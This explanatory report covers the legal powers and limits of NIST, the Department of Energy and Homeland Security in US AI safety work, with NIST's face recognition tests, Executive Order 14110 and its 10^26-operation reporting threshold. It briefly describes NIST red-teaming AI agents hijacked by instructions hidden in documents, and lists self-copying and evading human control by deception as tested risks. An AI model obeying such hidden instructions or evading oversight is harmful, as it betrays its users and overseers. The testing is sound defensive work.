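# Federal standard-setting for AI safety: the roles and limits of NIST, the Department of Energy and Homeland Security

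## What NIST, the Department of Energy and Homeland Security can and cannot do

US federal standard-setting for AI safety consists of writing test methods for AI, testing AI models and publishing advice on how to build and use them securely. Since 2023 presidents have given most of this work to three bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Homeland Security contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means sectors such as power, water, finance and health, whose failure would seriously harm the country. President Biden assigned the first large set of tasks in Executive Order 14110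 of October 2023. President Trump has since revoked that order and issued others. Neither president gave any of the three agencies the power to stop a company from releasing an AI model, and neither could have done so without new legislation.

### Standards, rules and what lies between

A standard is a published specification or practice, such as the dimensions of a screw thread, the steps of an encryption method or the way a laboratory should report a test result. Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard unless a law, a contract or a regulator adopts it. A rule is a legal requirement that an agency issues under a power Congress has delegated to it, and a company that breaks one may be fined or lose a license.

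The federal government has long preferred voluntary standards. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, NIST coordinates the government's standards activities with those of the private sector, but it has no control over other agencies' standards work, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*.

Voluntary standards can become binding, most clearly through procurement. A government can write a standard into a purchase contract, and the supplier must then meet it or lose the sale. Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which cover such things as encryption on government computers, are the established example. NIST drafts them, but their force comes from the Secretary of Commerce, who approves them, and from Congress. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made them "compulsory and binding" for federal computer systems, in NIST's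 summary. Agencies cannot waive a mandatory standard, and companies with government contracts come under the same act, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*. Other private firms may ignore FIPS, though many use them. The standards are not binding on national security systems, a legal category that includes classified military and intelligence networks.

This route is newer for AI. NIST lists an agreement between its center for testing frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when the government buys it. NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, has no standing comparable to FIPS. In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management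 Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would be largely redundant if agencies already had a statutory duty to use the framework.

Legislatures can also give a standard force by naming it in a law, and how much force depends on the wording. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares five states. Texas gives companies an affirmative defense against claims under its AI law if they show that they complied with NIST's framework or another recognized one. California requires developers of frontier models to disclose whether, and how far, they incorporate national and international standards, but they don't have to adopt any particular standard. New York's law is similar. A narrow Montana law requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.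 Colorado was the first to require deployers to align with NIST's framework or an equivalent, but a state working group struck the references to outside standards from its latest proposed revision of the law.

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and even without such a statute, judges often look to published standards to decide what that care was. One federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible on this point, "while not conclusive". Most states also admit such evidence in product liability cases. Following a standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee protection. Fryc cites cases in which manufacturers complied with industry standards and still fared badly on punitive damages, one because it had resisted a safer design because of its cost, and another because it knew of a remaining danger and gave no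 warning.

Fryc's conclusion that NIST's framework is turning into a de facto legal requirement is probably too strong for now. The decisions behind it concern defendants such as a school district, a cruise line, car makers and a tire maker, and courts hearing the lawsuits over chatbots have not yet settled whether the same reasoning applies to AI. Courts also consider reasonable care only after someone has been hurt, so liability can make a careless release expensive but does little to prevent one.

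### What each agency may do

NIST dates from 1901 and has never been a regulator. Its AI mandate comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Congress told NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, to take part in developing standards, and to work with the Department of Energy and other bodies toward a "voluntary risk management framework" within two years. It also allowed NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, on auditing and on benchmarks. A 2022 amendment added testbeds, controlled settings for finding out how AI systems fail or come under attack. The framework may not require the use of any specific product or service. The section of the U.S. Code that contains this mandate gives NIST no power to inspect a developer, demand access to a model, impose a fine or delay a release.

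Congress authorized funding for this mandate, rising from $64 million for fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million for 2025. An authorization permits funding, but the money is available only if Congress approves it separately in an appropriation.

The Department of Energy's strengths are its facilities and expertise. It has 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, where scientists design nuclear weapons, and it operates some of the world's fastest supercomputers. President Trump drew on these resources when he put the department in charge of a national effort to use AI in scientific research. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* reproduces his order of 24 November 2025.

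The Department of Energy also has legal custody of the country's nuclear weapons secrets, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the weapons themselves. Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data in a 1946 act and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, and only people with the right clearance may see it. An AI developer's own staff therefore cannot ordinarily judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is accurate without the department's help, because they are not supposed to know the right answer. This gives the department a good deal of influence, but a developer has to want the help, and the Act contains no licensing scheme for AI models.

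Homeland Security can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, mainly advises the private companies that own much of the country's critical infrastructure. CISA publishes warnings, offers scans and assessments, and passes on information about attacks, and the companies decide what to do. For civilian federal agencies, Congress has authorized the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on the security of their information systems. CISA administers these directives. A 2021 directive, for instance, set deadlines for agencies to repair software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. CISA urges private companies, such as power companies, to work from the same list of flaws, but the directive does not require them to. Military and intelligence systems are also outside these directives.

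President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity kept to that division. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a role for the Secretary of Homeland Security in defending civilian federal systems, which it lists separately from national security systems and those of the Department of War. Some other branches of Homeland Security do regulate companies. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, can impose cybersecurity requirements on pipeline operators, but those powers concern transport security and do not cover the release of AI models.

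Homeland Security and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, draw on NIST's guidance when they write mandates for federal agencies, according to the CIO Council's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. A NIST recommendation can therefore become mandatory, but only when another body orders it, and the order usually applies only within the government.

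### Why an executive order cannot fill the gap

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It is not a statute, and as Sehgal (2026) told Vermont's legislators in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, it survives a court challenge only if it is a constitutional use of the president's authority. A president can tell NIST to write a guideline on testing AI models because Congress has already allowed NIST to write guidelines. An order telling NIST to license AI models would lack that statutory basis.

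Presidents sometimes impose requirements on companies by executive order, using powers that Congress granted earlier. The usual example is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which, among other things, lets the president require companies to put certain government orders ahead of their other customers' orders. An executive order can direct the use of such a power or move it from one department to another, but it cannot expand the power.

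The Constitution also allows only Congress to appropriate money, and modern presidential orders end with standard clauses that reflect this limit. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), which President Trump signed on 8 September, is "subject to the availability of appropriations", leaves agencies' legal authority intact, and creates no new right that a private party could enforce against the government. An agency that receives a new task this way without a new appropriation has to pay for it from existing funds.

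A later president can also revoke an order immediately, without Congress. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Within days, Trump told senior advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under it, in an order published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation did not affect NIST's mandate under the 2020 Act, because only Congress can repeal a statute.

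### Evaluation, red-teaming and uplift

Most of the three agencies' work with AI models is some form of testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, a model attempts a fixed set of mathematics or programming problems and software scores the answers. Slides by NIST (2026) list automated evaluations of this sort. A pre-deployment evaluation is one that takes place before the public can use the model.

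In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Executive Order 14110, as reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". NIST's center built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) working there. An attacker can do this by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read. If red-teaming finds no flaws, the system may be sound, or the attackers may not have tried hard enough. NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models hold up against attackers who adapt.

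Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful or useful task with an AI model than without it. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help and another 100 attempt it with only a search engine. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can score very well on a biology examination and still provide little uplift if the information it provides is already easy to find or if the hard part of the task is manual skill. Uplift is closer than an examination score to what a government wants to know about misuse, but it is harder to measure because it requires human participants and a comparison group. Standard practice is still unsettled, and NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

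### Three names for one center, and a new name for AI

NIST's center for testing frontier models has changed its name twice:

NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which dates from November 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 change and kept the center inside NIST, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A few days earlier, Lutnick had described the center as a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The legal position had been the same under the old name. The center's current page, NIST's *Center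 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations.

The latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition plausibly includes spam filters, so it is much wider than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human.

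The order changed no agency's powers. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, but only Congress could enact it. Usage is mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that half of the 12 projects listed in the Department of Energy's "Super Intelligence" research awards had "AI" in their names, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley expects some trouble if federal documents come to differ in wording from state laws and international standards, most of which use "AI".

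## NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's face recognition tests began in 2000, according to *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, which Romine, then director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, presented to a House committee in February 2020. NIST had therefore been evaluating one kind of AI for two decades before any president asked it to test frontier models. The tests are voluntary, but developers from many countries take part and buyers rely on the results, so they are a useful yardstick for NIST's newer work. NIST first called the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test and later renamed the part that deals with identity the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

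### How a test works

To enter, a developer signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. Entry is free, but NIST does not accept anonymous entries and publishes all results with the organization's name. A developer can withdraw without a record of its participation only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot hide a poor score by withdrawing.

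The developer next adapts its software to NIST's published programming interface, runs it through a validation package and sends NIST an encrypted copy. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes these steps for one of the newer tests. NIST receives compiled code, which it can run without learning how the algorithm works.

NIST then checks that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's, measures the software's speed, runs the full evaluation and publishes a report. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes these steps and the rules that keep the test fair. NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the pictures it processes. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that organization and deletes its reports. A developer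 may normally submit only one algorithm every four months, partly because more frequent entries would let it tune its product to the test data.

The developers never see the test images. These come from working databases at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and include visa photographs and police mugshots.

### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score is at or above it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it fails to match.

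Suppose a tester has ten pairs of photos in which both photos show the same person, and ten pairs in which they show different people. The same-person pairs score 55, 64, 72, 76, 81, 85, 88, 90, 92 and 95. The different-person pairs score 8, 12, 15, 21, 26, 30, 37, 44, 58 and 68.

| Threshold | False matches | False match rate | False non-matches | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 of 10 (58, 68) | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
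| 60 | 1 of 10 (68) | 10% | 1 of 10 (55) | 10% |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 (55, 64) | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 rejects all the impostor pairs but also two genuine pairs. No threshold eliminates both errors, because one pair of strangers scores higher (68) than two of the genuine pairs. Reducing both error rates at once requires an algorithm that separates the two sets of scores more widely. The right threshold depends on the use. A high one suits unlocking a phone, because the owner can try again after a false non-match, while a false match lets a stranger in.

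When a system searches a whole database for one face, the chance of a false match grows with the number of entries. If the software compares the face with each of N entries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate. When this chance is small, it is roughly N × FMR.

### The 2019 demographic study

NIST's best-known use of these methods is a study of whether error rates differ between groups of people. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NIST IR 8280), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

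False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False matches were two to five times as common among women as among men, and more common among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

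Some algorithms did not follow this pattern. Several from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter, though Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. They also could detect no difference in false positives between groups in some developers' database-search algorithms. One of these, from the Japanese company NEC, was among the most accurate they had tested.

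The team measured every group at the same threshold because most real systems use a single threshold. Many academic studies instead adjusted the threshold to give each group the same false match rate and then compared false non-matches, which hid the differences in false match rates, the larger of the two.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, uses a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men to respond to readers who said the rates were tiny in any case. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, about 20% of searches for a woman who is not in the database will wrongly return someone, compared with 0.8% of searches for a man, even though the database contains fewer women.

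Critics have also faulted NIST for using better photographs than those in everyday use. The objection is fair for false non-matches, which poor lighting and bad camera angles make more common. It matters less for the main finding, because the large differences in false matches appeared in good photographs. NIST also mostly tests algorithms in isolation, so a good score is weak evidence about how a police department will use the software. Written material on the Maryland General Assembly's website lists other factors that affect a working system, including the size of the database and the training of the people who review the results.

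The study had some effect on purchasing. At the 2020 House hearing, Republican members pointed to Customs and Border Protection's plan to adopt an algorithm with no detectable demographic bias in NIST's results, according to Identity Week's *Homeland Security hearing on DHS face recognition use transcript*. Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition* reported that NIST also agreed to test the agency's whole face recognition process, including an upgraded NEC algorithm. But the study set no limit on how large a difference was acceptable, leaving that decision to others. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had ever formally specified such a limit for any biometric system.

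### What the current series shows

The tests now run continuously. In March 2026 the one-to-one matching series covered more than 350 algorithms, and two developers entered it for the first time, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. One of these newcomers, Iris ID, ranked 112th in its best category. Its software failed to match about 1.1% of pairs of border photographs of the same person when the threshold was set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

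Accuracy has improved greatly since the early tests. Romine described "massive gains" between 2013 and 2018 and attributed them to deep neural networks, which developers everywhere were adopting. By 2018, the best algorithms failed in only about a quarter of one percent of mugshot searches. NIST's tests documented these gains and may have encouraged them, but it is hard to say how much.

Differences in error rates between demographic groups have been harder to reduce. For each one-to-one algorithm, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists the lowest and highest false match rates for any group and the ratio between them. The December 2025 slides include an example from Innovatrics, which Biometric Update lists among the most accurate developers. At a single threshold, its algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

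The slides also compare algorithms that search a database. One produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of that gap arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, which gave searches for East Asian women more chances of a false match. Another algorithm, searching the same database, kept its false positive rate for every group within three times its rate for Eastern European women. Buyers can therefore use the published results to avoid the largest disparities, though some developers have not fixed the problem after six years of such results.

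### Would the same method work for frontier AI safety?

NIST's face recognition tests benefited from a fixed task, known right answers, hidden data and developers who wanted a ranking. Tests of whether a frontier model is safe have each of these only in part.

Since 2000, NIST has tested how well face recognition products can tell whether two photographs show the same person. Because the task stays the same, NIST can put hundreds of products through one procedure and compare results over many years. A frontier model, by contrast, can write software, explain chemistry or operate a computer, and the danger depends on who is using it, with what tools and for what purpose. A tester can still set a narrow task, such as finding a known flaw in a particular program, but a model that fails it may succeed at a slightly different one. NIST's guidance has moved away from a single test. A draft from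 August 2026 helps organizations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Government records identify the person in each photograph, apart from a small number of clerical errors, so NIST can check whether an algorithm's answers are right. Large collections of photographs also let NIST study many examples of rare mistakes. A thousand photographs, each of a different person, can be paired in 499,500 ways, so even an error that happens once in 100,000 comparisons will turn up if the collection is large enough.

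Testers cannot stage many catastrophes to measure how often a model contributes to one, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless versions of a dangerous procedure, and then have to argue about how well these predict the real thing. Even if a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three thousand trials without a failure would thus leave open a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. This limit holds only if the trials resemble what a determined attacker would do.

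NIST can keep its test photographs secret because developers submit their software to NIST, which runs it without an outside connection. Developers of the strongest commercial AI models usually keep them on their own servers. A tester who uses such a model over the internet sends the test questions to the developer and must trust it not to keep or learn from them. Otherwise, the developer has to hand over the model itself, its most valuable asset. In March 2026, NIST announced a research collaboration on evaluation that covers the requirements of both AI developers and data owners.

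Some of the best safety tests would also have to stay secret. Questions about nuclear weapons may contain Restricted Data, and a detailed set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. The public may learn little about a classified test beyond the overall result. NIST keeps its face images private too, but it published more than 1,200 pages of charts with the 2019 study, so outsiders could examine how each algorithm performed.

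Face recognition developers want a good NIST ranking because customers reward it. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes NIST evaluation as a basic expectation for many public and private contracts, and some contracts explicitly require it. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) publicized its top results in the database-search test in a press release. An interviewee told AFCEA, an association for defense communications and electronics, that seeing a rival do much better can also send a developer "back to the drawing board".

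Safety gives developers a weaker reason to compete. Few customers choose a chatbot because it is bad at helping strangers make weapons, and most of the people such a weapon would harm are not customers. A low score for dangerous capability may also just mean that the model is weak. The demographic results are the nearest parallel, since the person a system wrongly identifies is often not its buyer. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that a prime incentive for developers was to reduce false non-matches overall, and that NIST planned to report results in a way that would push them to equalize false matches across groups as well. The differences that remain suggest that a ranking works best on qualities buyers pay for. Some kinds of AI safety fit that description. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email, for instance, has good reason to want one that attackers cannot easily hijack.

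### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program that applies the same approach to general AI models by testing them on data their developers have not seen (NIST, 2026). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs both AITE and the face recognition tests.

Participants in AITE provide either data or models. A data provider supplies an original, unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. In the first three tasks, models that handle both images and text analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was due to begin in August.

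According to NIST's road map (2026), the program began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand in four phases toward hundreds of tasks and fully automated testing, but has given no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. It also plans a public leaderboard that names each model and reports its scores with their uncertainty.

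Like the face recognition tests, AITE therefore uses hidden data, and each of its tests has a fixed task and common scoring. Whether the answers are as reliable as the identities in a passport database will depend on each data provider. It is too early to say whether developers will want the ranking. Face recognition developers had good commercial reasons to enter NIST's tests, but AITE does not yet have a comparable group of buyers who ask for its scores.

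NIST's own documents describe AITE as a program that measures performance, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) calls it "focused on AI model safety analysis". A model's skill with genomics images reveals little about whether it would help someone misuse genomics. The platform could host some safety tests later if a data provider supplied them. NIST plans to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data, so tests that use nuclear weapons secrets would have to take place elsewhere.

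## Executive Order 14110 and the tasks it gave each agency

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the agencies between 90 and 270 days for most of their first tasks on AI safety, whereas NIST had two decades to develop its face recognition tests. The order also covers visas, patents, health care and much else. Its section on safety and security divides most of the work among the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text of that section.

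### What each agency had to do

The deadlines in this table run from the day Biden signed the order. Most of the outcomes come from a July 2024 White House statement.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Outcome by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Write companion guides for generative AI to its risk framework and its secure software framework | 26 July 2024 | Final documents |
| NIST | Establish guidelines and procedures for red-teaming | 26 July 2024 | Draft guidelines on misuse, open for public comment in July |
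| Energy | Plan tools and testbeds for nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy risks, and build them as funds allow | 26 July 2024 | Testbeds in use |
| Homeland Security | Work NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure | 27 April 2024 | Complete on time, according to the White House |
| Homeland Security | Report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 27 April 2024 | Complete on time, according to the White House |
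| Homeland Security | Set up an AI Safety and Security Board of outside advisers | None | Board created in April 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in civilian government software, then report | 27 April and 26 July 2024 | Pilot run and findings reported |
| Commerce | Require developers of the largest models, and owners of the largest computing clusters, to report to the government | 28 January 2024 | One mandatory survey in January, and a proposed rule in September |
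| Commerce | Report to the president on models whose weights anyone can download | 26 July 2024 | Report written by July, with publication to follow |

The Department of Energy's tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, so they would not be outdated as soon as developers released stronger models. The department also had to develop guardrails against the dangers it was testing for. Homeland Security's weapons report had to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing the training, release and use of dangerous models.

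Biden planned to turn some of the voluntary guidance into requirements. Once Homeland Security finished its infrastructure guidelines, his national security adviser and budget director had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. Agencies that regulated power, transport or other sectors would have used their existing powers to do this. If Homeland Security finished on its deadline, the 240 days ended on 23 December 2024, leaving very little time to complete a regulation before Biden left office four weeks later.

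Executive Order 14110 also used research grants to create binding requirements. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to buy part of a dangerous virus from them. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders and customers, NIST had to help develop the technical specifications, and Homeland Security had to stress-test the screening. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. This requirement would not have covered buyers using private money, but it gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen.

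### The reporting duty

Most of the tasks in the table produced advice, research or a report to the president, but Commerce's reporting requirement placed a legal duty on private companies. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act.

The duty applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and has a wide range of uses. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. Examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction,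 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards against these uses.

These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report red-team results and what they had done in response. These tests were supposed to be based on NIST's red-teaming guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company with alarming results would have had to disclose them to Commerce but could still have released the model.

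Under a separate law on economic emergencies, Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks.

### What 10^26 operations means

The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger, which is hard to judge before a model is built. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations, such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, and few if any would have reached 10^26.

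A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing power used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. In a standard model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

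Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

This total is 60% of the threshold, so the company does not have to report. If it uses 40 trillion tokens instead, the total doubles to 1.2 × 10^26 and the company must report. A biological model with 20 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, has a total of 1.2 × 10^23, just over the lower threshold.

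The order also covered any computing cluster in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% the same number of operations would take about 29 days.

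A company can estimate these figures before it starts training, and an official can check them without deciding what counts as dangerous. But they don't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. As training becomes more efficient, a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. Biden therefore told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

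### The rule that Commerce proposed

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which mostly deals with export controls but also surveys industries that matter to defense. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Major AI developers and providers of computing power had answered by September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

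Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis", which one survey did not provide, and the bureau took much longer to propose a permanent system. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024), published that July, described a regulatory agenda that still listed the rule at the "prerule" stage. The bureau published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, more than ten months after Biden signed the order.

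Under the proposed rule, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it had, or planned within the next six months, any training run above 10^26 operations or any cluster above the threshold. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing.

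The bureau also said it would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the convention behind the factor of six in the rule of thumb. Counting the pair as one would have halved the total and let a company run a training job of nearly 2 × 10^26 operations without reporting it. The bureau included fine-tuning in training, so a company could not leave out the later stages of its work. It raised the connection speed in the reporting threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models to a separate survey.

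The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds, and that the 10^26 figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, which is a small burden for businesses of this size.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, recommended a voluntary channel for individual employees and third parties to submit information. This would have addressed a weakness in the proposal,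 which relied almost entirely on what companies chose to test and how they described the results.

Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. It remained on the department's spring 2025 agenda, under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). By then President Trump had revoked the order behind it. The same agenda included plans to rescind Biden's rule on exports of AI chips, so the listing was not simply left over from the previous administration. But an agenda entry does not commit an agency to act, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) classes the rule as proposed and not enacted.

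### What "on schedule" meant

In July 2024 the White House announced, based on the agencies' own reports, that they had completed all of the order's 270-day actions and every earlier task on time. The results ranged from working equipment to drafts.

NIST had finished its companion guides, which any company could use, but its center for testing frontier models had only released a draft of its misuse guidelines for public comment. Biden had told NIST to "establish" guidelines for red-teaming, and a draft only loosely meets that instruction. This mattered because companies required to report to Commerce would keep reporting tests of their own design until NIST's guidance was ready.

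The report on models with downloadable weights also counted as complete, although the White House said Commerce had "prepared and will soon release" it. This was consistent with the order's wording, which required Commerce to submit the report to the president by the deadline but not to publish it. Outsiders could not judge the report's quality until it was released.

The Department of Energy appears to have done more than the order required. The order called for a plan, which the department had to carry out only as far as the law and its funds allowed. The White House reported that the department was already using its testbeds to evaluate the safety and security of AI models, but did not give the number of models or any results. Homeland Security and the Department of Defense had also reported on their trials of AI for finding software flaws, but the White House did not disclose how many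 flaws they had found or fixed.

NIST also produced a plan for American work on international AI standards, as the order required. Agencies were to report on their priority actions 180 days later. Counting from the plan's July deadline, those reports were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes a tracker of 150 requirements in the order. The spreadsheet has separate columns for what the White House said, what the responsible agency said and what outsiders could verify. Stanford researchers marked a requirement "not verifiably implemented" if they could find no conclusive public evidence apart from White House fact sheets. They accepted that national security and lack of time can justify withholding some details.

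NIST's published guides would pass that test easily. A testbed inside a national laboratory might not, even if it worked well, so the label is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor work. In their assessment of the first 90 days, the researchers praised the administration's swift progress and found it more open about its AI order than earlier administrations had been about theirs (Stanford HAI, 2024).

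### Criticisms and replies

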